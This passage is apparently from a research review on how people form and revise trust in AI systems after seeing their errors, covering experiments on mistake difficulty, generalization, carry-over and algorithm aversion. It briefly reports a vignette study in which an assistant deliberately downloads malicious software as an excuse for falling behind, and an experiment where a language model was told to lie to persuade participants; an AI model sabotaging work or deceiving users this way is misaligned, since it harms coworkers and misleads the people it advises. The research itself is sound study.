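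Members of the easy-mistake group rejected about 10.8 labels on average and later reported about 10.2 errors. If easy mistakes also weighed more heavily once people had spotted them, this group should have remembered more errors than it had marked. The other two groups did report more errors than they had marked, perhaps because they remembered their doubts. Ratings of overall performance on a seven-point scale did not differ significantly between easy and difficult mistakes (5.29 against 5.49).

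| Experiment | Measure | After easy mistakes | After harder or more reasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papenmeier and colleagues, product labels | Remembered accuracy | 66% | 73% (difficult), 78% (impossible) |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, parenting chatbot | Share choosing the chatbot | 39% | 49% |
| Anthis and colleagues, diagrams | Average bid | $0.23 | $0.25 (not significant) |

### Why the results might differ

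One likely reason is that Anthis and colleagues gave every participant a summary with the exact error rate just before the bidding. In the experiment with product labels, easy mistakes lowered trust because people counted them and overlooked many of the others. The summary corrected any such miscount. This tested more cleanly whether difficulty matters in itself, but ordinary users don't get a tally. They may notice every absurd answer and miss the subtle errors, in which case easy mistakes would lower their trust more even if they treated all the mistakes they noticed alike.

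The summary cannot fully explain the result, because participants in the maths experiment also learned whether the answer was right, yet difficulty still affected their estimates. Anthis and colleagues suggest that easy mistakes may change what people believe about a tool without changing what they bid for it. In everyday life, people can have good reasons to use a tool they don't trust. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an interview study, describes people who kept using chatbots after serious failures because they felt the tools let them do more. An American medical student whose chatbot had invented a key figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

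That explanation fits the diagram experiment less well. The only reason to buy an attempt there was the chance of winning 50 cents, so a participant who thought success less likely should have bid less. Noise in the bids is a simpler explanation. The parents' behaviour also changed with their beliefs, although choosing a link cost them nothing.

Alternatively, participants may have learned where the tool failed. Someone who saw it fail on the five simplest diagrams and succeed on the five most complex could reasonably bid little for simple diagrams and a lot for complex ones, and someone who saw the opposite pattern would do the reverse. Their average bids over eight diagrams of mixed difficulty could then be the same, even though they had learned very different things. The main analysis compares only these averages, so it would miss this kind of learning. In the ability model, by contrast,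 failure on an easy task lowers expectations for every task.

In another setting, people made good use of a failure pattern they understood. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people worked with an AI that controlled units in a battle game. The researchers had rigged the AI to stop attacking under certain conditions, for instance when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood the condition made better choices about when to use the AI. They could also lure enemies out of that corner to keep the AI fighting.

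The diagrams may also have differed too little in difficulty. A seven-node diagram takes longer to draw than a three-node one, but nearly anyone can draw either correctly, so all the errors in this experiment were easy mistakes. The maths problems covered a much wider range of difficulty. Participants did expect the tool to need more attempts for the more complex diagrams, so they saw some difference, but failing to draw seven connected nodes may have looked almost as silly as failing to draw three.

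People in the target-detection experiments could also look for the target themselves instead of relying on the aid. *Transparent systems, opaque results* notes that a harder task can make people depend more on an aid because they feel less able to do the task alone, while seeing the aid make errors pushes them to depend on it less. An aid that misses an obvious target gives the operator a reason to think she is the better judge, and she can immediately overrule it. A bidder in the diagram experiment, however, could not draw the diagram herself and collect the prize.

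Familiarity with AI might matter too. In the diagram experiment, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while the others did not. If this difference is real, it could help explain the maths result, because few of the people in that part of the study had used AI. But the subgroup analysis was exploratory and is suspiciously precise. For a comparison within one of the six groups, the paper gives a standard error of one cent, the same as for the main comparison of all 577 participants. That would be hard to get unless the analysis treated each person's eight bids as coming from eight different people, which would make the result look far more certain than it is.

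### Expected failures and clear failures

To explain their result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish between *alignment* and *clarity*. A tool's performance is aligned if it succeeds and fails where the user expected it to. It is clear if the user is confident they know what the tool can and cannot do. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because a user whose expectations are roughly right needs fewer observations. But users can also reach clarity through long experience, or because the pattern of failures is obvious.

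A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Its abilities are nothing like a person's, but people use it without hesitation because they know what it can do. In the diagram experiment, people expected errors on hard diagrams but not on easy ones. Both kinds of error followed a simple rule based on the size of the diagram, and each participant saw the diagrams in an order that made the rule easier to spot. If people care mostly about how clear the pattern of errors is, they would have had little reason to bid differently in the two cases.

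The experiment did not vary clarity, so its result cannot confirm this hypothesis. The researchers propose a follow-up in which some errors occur at random or depend on a detail that is hard to notice, such as an unusual character in a label. They expect an obscure pattern to reduce reliance more than an unexpected one.

Spot checks outside the laboratory rarely produce a pattern as clear as the one in this experiment. A user who sees a chatbot miscount the mugs in a photograph does not know whether it will fail on all photographs, on all counting tasks or only on crowded pictures. With so little evidence, her guess will depend heavily on what she already believes about AI.

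## How people predict one answer from another

A user who sees a chatbot miscount the mugs in one photograph has to decide what to expect from it on other questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measures how people make such predictions. It defines the *human generalization function*, *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), as a person's belief that a model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after she has seen how it answered question *x*′.

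The function describes what people believe, accurately or not. It covers pairs of single questions, whereas Biswas and colleagues studied how trust carries over between whole tasks.

### One revealed answer at a time

For each example in the survey, a respondent first estimated how likely a large language model was to answer a question correctly. She then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise her estimate. The difference between her two estimates shows how much the revealed answer changed her mind.

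The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two collections that developers use to test language models. MMLU supplied 57 tasks on school and university subjects and practical fields such as law. BIG-Bench Hard supplied the other 22, which its makers picked because language models did poorly on them. Each respondent had to pass two comprehension checks and then worked through 15 pairs of questions.

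In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one usually didn't change people's estimates for the other. If people judged an AI by a single level of ability, as in Dreyfuss and Raux's ability model, every answer would shift every estimate at least slightly. The respondents seem to have thought that many subjects were unrelated, though some may have ignored changes too small to be worth entering.

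Random pairs were therefore an inefficient way to study how beliefs change, so the researchers split the survey into seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions and the rest from elsewhere. Statisticians call this a bandit method, after the slot machine, because it resembles a gambler who mostly plays the machine that has paid best so far but keeps trying the others in case one is better.

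The survey produced 18,972 examples, of which 18,480 came from the seven stages. The other 492 are pairs that at least eight people judged in a final round, with the majority response counting as the result. Belief changes are much more common in this dataset than they would be among random questions because of how the researchers chose the pairs.

### Which answers change people's minds

Vafa and colleagues used the 492 pairs to test how well a computer could predict whether people would change their estimates. The best predictor, BERT, scored 0.81, meaning that given one pair that changed people's minds and one that did not, it would pick out the first 81% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50. A simple formula using only whether the revealed answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised the score to 0.69. People's generalizations therefore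 follow patterns beyond the subject of the question.

BERT's score of 0.81 is probably higher than it would be on ordinary pairs. Two thirds of the test pairs came from the top 1% of the bandit's predictions and the rest from the bottom 1%, and these extremes are easier to tell apart. Only 43% of the test pairs led most people to change their estimates. Even if all of those came from the top group, about a third of the pairs predicted to be most likely to change people's minds did not.

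GPT-4 scored only 0.64, and the paper suggests that larger models may have lost some of the information needed for this task. But the comparison is not a fair test of size, because GPT-4 was given ten examples while BERT was trained on more than 18,000. Among the models trained on the full set, the larger version of Meta's Llama-2 scored higher than the smaller one.

Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. The researchers had BERT predict people's reactions to 10,000 random question pairs, once with the revealed question answered correctly and once with it answered incorrectly. The average predicted chance of a belief change was 32% after a right answer and 46% after a wrong one. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because BERT was trained on data full of belief changes, but the survey responses show the same gap.

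A gap like this can be reasonable, as the Beta calculation illustrates. The figures cover how often people changed their estimates but not by how much, so they can't show whether people overreacted.

The difficulty of the questions seems to have mattered too. In one example, BERT predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would barely change people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer probably would change them. The ability model would predict the same. One respondent explained a change in expectations by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

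Other respondents relied on their ideas about computers. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know." Few people would say the same of a stranger, so this respondent was not judging the model as she would judge a person. Human projection is therefore only part of how people generalize. Stereotypes about machines can also mislead them. For example, ChatGPT 3.5 failed about a fifth of the school maths problems that Dreyfuss and Raux gave it.

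### How a better model can do worse

Developers usually compare models on a fixed set of questions. If one model answers everything that another can answer and more besides, it will score at least as well on any such set. But users choose which questions to ask, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's performance in use as

performance in use = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*)

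where *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of the model's work that consists of question *x*, and *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it does not. A better model has more ones, but it may also lead people to give it different work.

In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. This would be very strange in a person, because students learn single-variable calculus first. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may well conclude that it can do all three.

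Suppose each subject has 100 questions. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. She gives the second model all three subjects, and it gets 200 out of 300 right, or 67%. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, yet a smaller share of its answers are right.

Whether she is worse off depends on how much a wrong answer harms her. The second model gives her 100 more right answers than the first, along with 100 wrong ones. The two models are equally useful to her if a wrong answer harms her as much as a right one helps, and the weaker model is better if a wrong answer does more harm than that. She could have found the problem by asking a few questions on single-variable calculus, but she had no reason to think she needed to.

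The paper also proves that such a reversal is possible for almost any two models. The better one only has to get one question wrong, and the weaker one only has to get one right. If a user asks the better model only a question it fails, and the weaker model only a question it can answer, the better model scores 0% and the weaker one 100%. No real user would behave like this, so the proof does not show that reversals are common.

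People can also overestimate how closely an AI's choices match their own in decisions that depend on personal preferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people in the United States predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user in problems such as how much to bet or how much money to share. For every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose themselves than to what GPT-4o chose.

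In their theoretical model, a user with this bias can end up worse off when an AI system improves. Suppose her loss is the square of the distance between the choice made for her and her ideal choice. A safe default gives her an average loss of 1, and working out the ideal choice herself would take more effort than it is worth. The AI misses her ideal by 2.1, but she notices only half of the error. She expects a loss of 1.05², or about 1.10, from delegating, so she sticks with the default.

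Then the company releases a version that misses by only 1.9. She now expects to lose 0.95², or about 0.90, which is better than the default, so she delegates. Her actual loss is 1.9², or 3.61. The new version is better than the old one, but it improved just enough that she now uses it when she should still have chosen the default.

### Larger models and costly mistakes

To see whether real models had this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. They scored each model by how well people's expectations would match its answers. If *b* is a person's confidence that the model will be right, a right answer earns *b* points and a wrong one earns *α*(1 − *b*). Higher confidence therefore raises the score when the model is right and lowers it when the model is wrong.

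*α* is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. A user whose confidence in an answer is *b* gains *b* on average by relying on it and loses *α*(1 − *b*), so relying on it is worthwhile only if *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). She needs to be 50% confident if a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 99% confident if it does 99 times as much harm. The researchers divided each total by the highest possible total, so every score fell between 0 and 1.

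| Confidence needed | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 did best when mistakes had minor consequences and worst when they had the most serious ones, while Alpaca did the reverse. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence and therefore do worse where mistakes matter most.

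The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% level, wrong answers count so heavily that the score is almost entirely the average of 1 − *b* on the questions a model got wrong. The scores of 0.392 and 0.379 therefore mean that people would have been about 61% confident in Alpaca's wrong answers and about 62% confident in GPT-4's. This tiny difference comes from a sample of 500 question pairs. The confidence figures are also estimates based on BERT's predictions, since nobody in the survey judged these eight models by name.

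The score also barely reflects that GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes. One model might get 50 of 100 questions wrong and another 15. If a user relies on each answer with a probability equal to her confidence, then at 61% confidence in the first model and 62% in the second, she would accept about 30 wrong answers from the first and about 9 from the second. Both models would score about 0.39 at the 99% level, although the second would do her much less harm.

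The ranking also depends on the choice of formula. The paper's appendix repeats the comparison with another common measure of accuracy, which penalizes confident errors more severely. GPT-4 then comes first at the 95% level and falls to last place only at 99%. The figures suggest that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than those of much weaker models, but they do not establish that people would have been better off with Alpaca.

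### When similar questions get different answers

All eight models are long out of date, so their ranking is now mainly of historical interest, but it still matters whether one answer from an AI system is a good guide to the next. Several examples from Llama-2 (70B) show that it might not be. The model tracked the positions of players on a football team correctly in one problem and failed in another with almost the same wording. It also correctly answered a question about what David Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two simple actions was clearly wrong. In each case, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

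The same way of generalizing may predict people's answers better than an AI's. In a small additional survey, respondents predicted whether answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles would be right. When they were confident that an answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person than from an AI. Prejudice against AI cannot explain the difference, because respondents didn't know which answers came from an AI. However, the human answers came from only 15 people and covered only these two kinds of question.

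Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam can test people with a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so one or two questions are enough to find it. An AI system may go wrong in ways no person would, and the exam may then miss the problem.

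Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology correctly 94.2% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, the models failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example of it. They also misjudged just over a quarter of ready-made examples, compared with the half that guessing would have got wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

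A user who spot-checked these models by asking for a definition would have learned much less about them than she thought. Seeing a model also use the concept correctly several times helped only modestly. But the researchers did not measure how often people who can define a concept fail to apply it, and newer models have since surpassed all seven.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 current models, and their results are more encouraging for users who have seen a mistake. Failures cluster in certain families of related prompts, but mostly because a model fails the same prompt repeatedly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 95.6% of prompts correctly on one try. If its errors were completely random, it would have got all sixteen tries in a family right about 49% of the time. Allowing for its tendency to fail the same prompt again raises this to 77.4%. The actual figure was 80.5%, so the similarity between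 prompts in a family adds only about three points.

Across the top 12 models, the correlation between failures on related prompts was between 0.09 and 0.20. As a rough illustration, if a model fails 5% of prompts and the correlation is 0.15, one failure raises the chance that it fails a related prompt to 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95, or about 19%. One success lowers that chance only to about 4%. It is therefore sensible for people to change their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. But a user who assumes after one failure that the model will fail a related prompt would be wrong about four times out of five.

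It can be hard to tell which of several related prompts a model will get wrong. The researchers had checked that all four prompts in one family of spatial puzzles used the same logic, yet 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That prompt produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 in 324 for the other three combined.

Generalizing from one kind of task to another is even riskier. Kelly and colleagues compared people's accuracy with the models' accuracy in 19 categories and found a correlation of −0.64, so the models tended to do worse where people did better. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for the models. The team wrote these prompts to make models fail, so the correlation would probably differ for everyday questions. Still, a user who sees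 a model solve a logic puzzle and expects it to count the mugs in a photograph would be assuming that models do better on tasks that are easier for people, and these results showed the opposite tendency.

What people find hard and what models find hard may not become more alike as models improve. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that as models get better at reasoning, they solve more of the problems that people find hard, and that how hard a problem is for people may become a worse guide to whether a model will struggle with it.

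### One answer from an unnamed model

Vafa and colleagues showed survey respondents a single answer before each prediction, but most users see many. The researchers suggest that Bayes' rule could combine the effects of several answers under certain assumptions, which they did not test. But a change in belief too small to report after one answer might become important after ten. A user may learn nothing about a model's chemistry from one good answer about history, but ten good answers in ten different subjects could reasonably make her more optimistic about an eleventh.

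Respondents also judged a hypothetical model with no name. Real users know they are using ChatGPT or Claude, and they have often read about it or tried an earlier version, which could make one answer matter less. But they may still expect less of a good system after seeing another one fail. The abstract of *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) describes four experiments in which people generalized more broadly from an AI error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes.

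The survey paid a flat $2.50, so respondents earned nothing extra for careful predictions. This may have made them more likely to leave their first estimate unchanged. Some of the pairs that appeared to have no effect might have had one if respondents had been paid more for accurate predictions.

Benchmark questions are also unlike much of what people ask AI systems to do, because each one had a single correct answer and was at most 750 characters long. Whether an email to a client is good, for example, depends partly on the sender's taste. He and colleagues found that when people predicted an AI's choices in decisions that depend on preference, their predictions leaned towards what they would choose themselves. People who would bet a lot predicted a higher average bet for GPT-4o than cautious people predicted, although both groups were predicting the same average. People with more experience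 of AI were no more accurate. A second group projected their own preferences to a similar degree when predicting other people's choices, so this tendency is not specific to AI.

Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalizations to change as they learned more about language models, and suggested developing tools to help users see where a model does well. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied teaching users the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. In their user study, this helped people anticipate where the model would likely fail, but it did not make people and the model more accurate as a team. They also concluded that automatic methods for discovering such patterns need to improve. There may be fewer patterns to teach for the newest models, since among the top 12 in Kelly and colleagues' tests, most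 of the families with any failure had only one prompt that caused it.

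## How beliefs carry over between tasks

Many people use one chatbot for several kinds of work. A student who has seen it correct the grammar in her essay may then ask it to plan a trip, with some expectation of how well it will do. *Carry-over* is the effect that the trust a user forms on one task has on their trust in the next.

Biswas and colleagues measured how beliefs carry over between tasks, using 240 adults in the United States and a simulated assistant that did three tasks. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking sentences for grammar mistakes, 60% when planning a day's travel, and 90% when answering questions about images. The researchers scripted its answers to keep these rates fixed and did not try to match any real product.

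Participants did the tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each, for a total of 7,200 rounds across all participants. Before starting a task, they estimated the chance that the assistant's next answer would be right. In each round, they either answered the question themselves or let the assistant answer for them, and they earned a bonus for good performance. They then saw the correct answer next to the assistant's and gave a new estimate.

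### What people brought to the next task

If a participant's final estimate on one task was ten points higher, her first estimate on the next task was 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. Someone who finished a task at 80% would therefore start the next one roughly 12 to 17 points above someone who finished at 40%.

Some of this apparent carry-over may be due to personality. Optimistic people give high estimates on every task, which would look like carry-over even if they learned nothing from one task about another. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a first estimate about 8 points higher. Biswas and colleagues found that their result held after adjusting for AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking, but they did not adjust for general trust, the strongest predictor of the three.

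Another analysis compared each participant only with herself, so that stable differences in optimism could not inflate the carry-over. The carry-over shrank to 0.4 points for every ten and was no longer significant. But this analysis probably underestimates it. A participant who starts her second task with a high estimate also tends to finish it with one. Because her starting estimate was already high, it tends to fall between the second task and the third, which partly hides any carry-over from her final estimate.

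The tasks came in random order, which allows a cleaner comparison. Ten extra points of actual accuracy on the previous task raised the next starting estimate by 0.9 points. People who came to travel planning from the image questions would have started about 5 points higher than people who came from grammar. Final estimates probably differed less than the true accuracies did. If they differed by half as much, a ten-point difference in final estimates would have raised the next starting estimate by nearly 2 points. So the effect seems real but may be smaller than the headline figure.

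### When carry-over makes sense

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would carry no beliefs about the AI from one task to another, since the tasks are unrelated. But the same system did every task, and doing well on one may be a sign that it is better overall, so some carry-over could be reasonable.

Suppose AI systems vary in overall quality with a standard deviation of *q*, and a system's accuracy on any one task varies around its overall level with a standard deviation of *d*. A user who has learned how accurate a system is on one task should then adjust her estimate for another by this share of the surprise:

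rational carry-over = *q*² / (*q*² + *d*²)

If *q* is 10 points and *d* is 15, the share is 100/325, or about 3 points for every 10, which matches what the participants did. If the system is more jagged and *d* is 30, the share falls to 1 point for every 10. A share of zero would be right only if all systems were equally good overall.

In this experiment, carry-over happened to mislead people. The assistant had one task at 30%, one at 60% and one at 90%, so participants who had just seen the 90% task faced an average of 45% on the other two, while those who had just seen the 30% task faced an average of 75%. They had no way of knowing this, so it would be unfair to call them irrational for expecting a good assistant to stay good. A wrong starting estimate also does little harm if the user corrects it quickly.

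### Half the Bayesian rate

The participants were slow to correct their estimates. How much each person should have revised her first estimate depended on how firmly she held it. To measure this, Biswas and colleagues asked her what she would think of the assistant if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong.

Suppose she starts at 60% and says she would go up to 64% after a right answer and down to 54% after a wrong one. These replies fit a Beta distribution with a weight of nine earlier observations. The correct change after each new answer is then

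change = (result − current Bayesian estimate) / (*n*₀ + *t*)

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n*₀ is the weight of the first estimate, and *t* is the number of answers so far. If the first answer is wrong, the change is (0 − 0.60)/(9 + 1), so she should drop 6 points to 54%. If the second is right, the change is (1 − 0.54)/(9 + 2), and she should go back up 4 points to 58%.

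On average, people changed their beliefs 0.52 times as much as this calculation prescribes. At that rate, the woman in the example would lower her estimate by about 3 points after the wrong answer and raise it again by about 2 after the right one. The calculation was based on the participants' own replies, so they changed their minds about half as much as they had implied they would.

Measurement error may explain part of the shortfall. Random error in replies to hypothetical questions carries into the calculated steps and pulls the measured rate towards zero. Many replies also failed basic checks, such as by implying more trust after a mistake than after a success. The strictest version of the analysis kept only 3,430 of the 7,200 rounds, although looser versions gave similar rates of 0.47 to 0.49.

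Slow updating makes carry-over last longer. Suppose two users each give their first estimate as much weight as nine answers, but one starts a task 10 points higher because the assistant did well on something else. If both then see the same ten answers and follow Bayes' rule, the gap between them shrinks to less than 5 points. If they update at half that speed, the gap is still about 7 points.

Participants relied on the assistant more when they thought it was more accurate, but the relationship was weak. When a participant's estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher, the odds that they would let it answer were about a fifth higher, enough to move a 50% chance to just under 55%. People who felt more confident in their own ability handed over fewer questions. At the same estimate of the assistant's accuracy, the odds of handing over an image question were about three times the odds for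 a grammar question, perhaps because people felt they could judge a sentence without help.

### Walking away after an error

The idea that people change their minds slowly seems to conflict with a well-known finding, *algorithm aversion*. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies in which people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even though it forecast better than they did.

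In the first study, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer and predicted how well MBA students had done compared with their classmates. In a practice round of 15 students, some saw their own errors, some saw the model's, and some saw both, while the rest skipped the round. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students. The model was the better choice. Among those who saw both sets of practice forecasts, the model's forecasts were off by an average of 23 percentile points, compared with 27 for their own.

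In the largest study, which had 1,036 participants, the model outperformed people more easily. Participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model missed by about 4 ranks and people by about 8. A perfect forecast paid a dollar, and each rank of error cost 15 cents, so participants earned an average of 49 cents if they bet on the model and 30 cents if they bet on themselves. The counts in the table come from *Reproducing the original findings*, which recalculated this study's results from the public data and confirmed them.

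| What participants had seen | Number of people | Share who bet on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 267 | 54% |
| Only their own | 261 | 60% |
| Only the model's | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Seeing the model perform lowered the share of people who bet on it from 57% to 43%, while seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less willing to bet on themselves. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model and the human forecaster perform had watched the model win. The effect is large, but more than four in ten people in this study still chose the model after seeing it err, and almost half of those who had seen nothing chose themselves.

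In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested whether people react differently to the same record when it belongs to an AI. They showed 900 people 24 records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. Participants learned that the records came from AI forecasts of share prices, from human forecasts or from rolls of dice. For each record, they said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success.

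People were 56 percentage points more likely to count on the AI after a mostly successful record than after a mostly unsuccessful one. The figure was 61 points for human forecasters and 30 for dice. The gap between the AI and human forecasters was significant in one of the two main analyses but not the other. Neither analysis provides evidence that people react more strongly to an AI's record than to a person's.

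Participants then chose whether an AI or a human would supply one final record, and their choices showed something like algorithm aversion. About 82% of those who had seen only dice chose the AI, compared with about 57% of those who had seen AI records. Seeing human records had no such effect, since about 18% chose a human whether they had seen human records or dice. Half of the records overall were failures, so the AI may have disappointed people who expected more of it. But participants were paid for guessing whether a forecast would succeed, not for choosing an accurate one, and some may also have wanted to see something new.

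### How both results can hold

Biswas and colleagues compare people's belief updates with Bayes' rule, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues compare reactions to a model with reactions to a person. People could update too slowly about both the model and the person and still update faster about the model.

People's stated beliefs about a model and their choices to rely on it measure different things. When the options look close, an all-or-nothing choice can turn a small change in belief into a large change in behaviour. Someone who puts the model's chance of success at 62% and her own at 60% will bet on the model. If one error lowers her estimate of the model to 59%, she will switch to betting on herself, although her belief has hardly changed.

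Prior expectations also affect trust. In the airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. After seeing its forecasts, people lowered their estimate to 15, which was still far too high. If their initial expectation had carried the weight of nine observations, Bayes' rule would have lowered their estimate from 30 to about 18 after ten typical forecasts. A large drop in trust is therefore not necessarily an overreaction. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), summarizing earlier research, also reports that people often expect near-perfect performance from algorithms and quickly lose trust in them after errors.

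People were harsher on the model than on themselves in their bets and in their confidence ratings, which fell significantly for the model but not for their own forecasts. But the number of states they expected to be ranked perfectly fell by about half for both the model and themselves. Those who had seen no forecasts thought they would rank 17 states perfectly themselves, while those who had practised thought they would manage 8.

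Beliefs about accuracy do not fully explain the bets, either. Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated that the model missed by 6.5 ranks on average and that they missed by 8.3, yet 58% bet on themselves. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in both options chose the human. The same preference would have worked against the assistant in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, but it would not appear in their main analysis of updating, which covers only stated beliefs.

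One reason to forgive human errors is that people can learn. Participants thought they were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that were true, the model's past errors would be a better guide to its future performance than a person's past errors would be to theirs. But people in the airline study did not improve, and their estimates were off by about 8.3 ranks both in practice and when money was at stake.

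The word "aversion" also covers several behaviours. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment, and note that some influential evidence for aversion comes from people who had seen an algorithm err. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts any rejection of correct advice as aversion, and found a rate of about 45% among both the general public and people at the US military academy at West Point. Someone can reject correct advice without having seen the system make a mistake, so that rate is weak evidence of how people react to errors.

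A chatbot user's beliefs about the system most likely change too little, though her decision about whether to use it sometimes changes a lot. She is most likely to stop using the system after a few errors if she expected it to be nearly perfect and has another way to do the task that seems about as good.

### From one system to all of them

Beliefs can also carry over from one system to another. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) used a survey experiment with several algorithm-assisted tasks to study whether one algorithm's poor performance puts people off others. Biswas and colleagues report that it did, even though the algorithms were unrelated. Richardson and colleagues propose that a failure makes people think humans and AI can achieve less together. Theirs is a short conference paper, and most of the evidence comes from other work.

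Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023, *Algorithmic Transference*) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people on mistakes in government services, such as the allocation of benefits. Participants generalized one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalized one official's failure to other officials. They also saw algorithms as more similar to one another than people are. The four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* suggest the same pattern.

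In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied wrongdoing rather than mistakes. Participants read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and the download disrupted everyone else's work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to behave immorally.

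In the first study, with 720 people, the misconduct raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.7 to 3.9 and the rating for human assistants in general from 2.7 to 3.5. The difference between the two increases was not significant. In the second study, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. The rating for AIs rose from 2.5 to 3.6, while the rating for humans barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15.

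Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but the second study's comparison is uneven because everyone has met many people and has a settled opinion of humanity, which one story about an office assistant is unlikely to change. The gap was much smaller in the first study, where the groups were of similar breadth. After reading the story, participants in the second study still thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally. The assistant also did harm on purpose, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that gets a sum wrong.

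Distrust can reasonably spread from one AI system to another for the same reason that beliefs can reasonably carry over between tasks. Leading chatbots have more in common with one another than two officials do, because their makers use similar methods and training data, and different products sometimes run on the same model. For example, most of the models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same spatial puzzle. A user who saw one chatbot fail that puzzle would have been right to doubt that the others could solve it, but she would have learned much less about whether any of them could plan her trip.

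## Checking without knowing the right answer

In most of the experiments so far, participants found out whether the AI's answer was right. Biswas and colleagues, for example, showed the correct answer after every round. Ordinary users often lack this *ground-truth feedback* because they ask about things they don't know. They must then grade the answers themselves, and they miss some mistakes.

### Five conversations with an adviser

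In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how much feedback matters. They wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each. Half were about physics, and the rest covered probability, logic and general facts. One was which way a helium balloon moves in a car that accelerates forwards (forwards). Another was whether two people in a room of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday (they are). A group of 90 students got 47% of the questions right, which is no better than guessing.

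Each participant answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in separate text chats of up to five minutes, and could change their answer after each chat. The advisor was usually a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer and to lie if that helped. In the instructions, the researchers warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct.

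In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so twice, and an "unhelpful" one never did. All three agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, so participants could not tell them apart by how often they agreed. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

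| Fifth conversation | Feedback after each chat | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: a question the person was unsure about (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: a question the person was unsure about (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: a question the person had right and felt sure about (106 people) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
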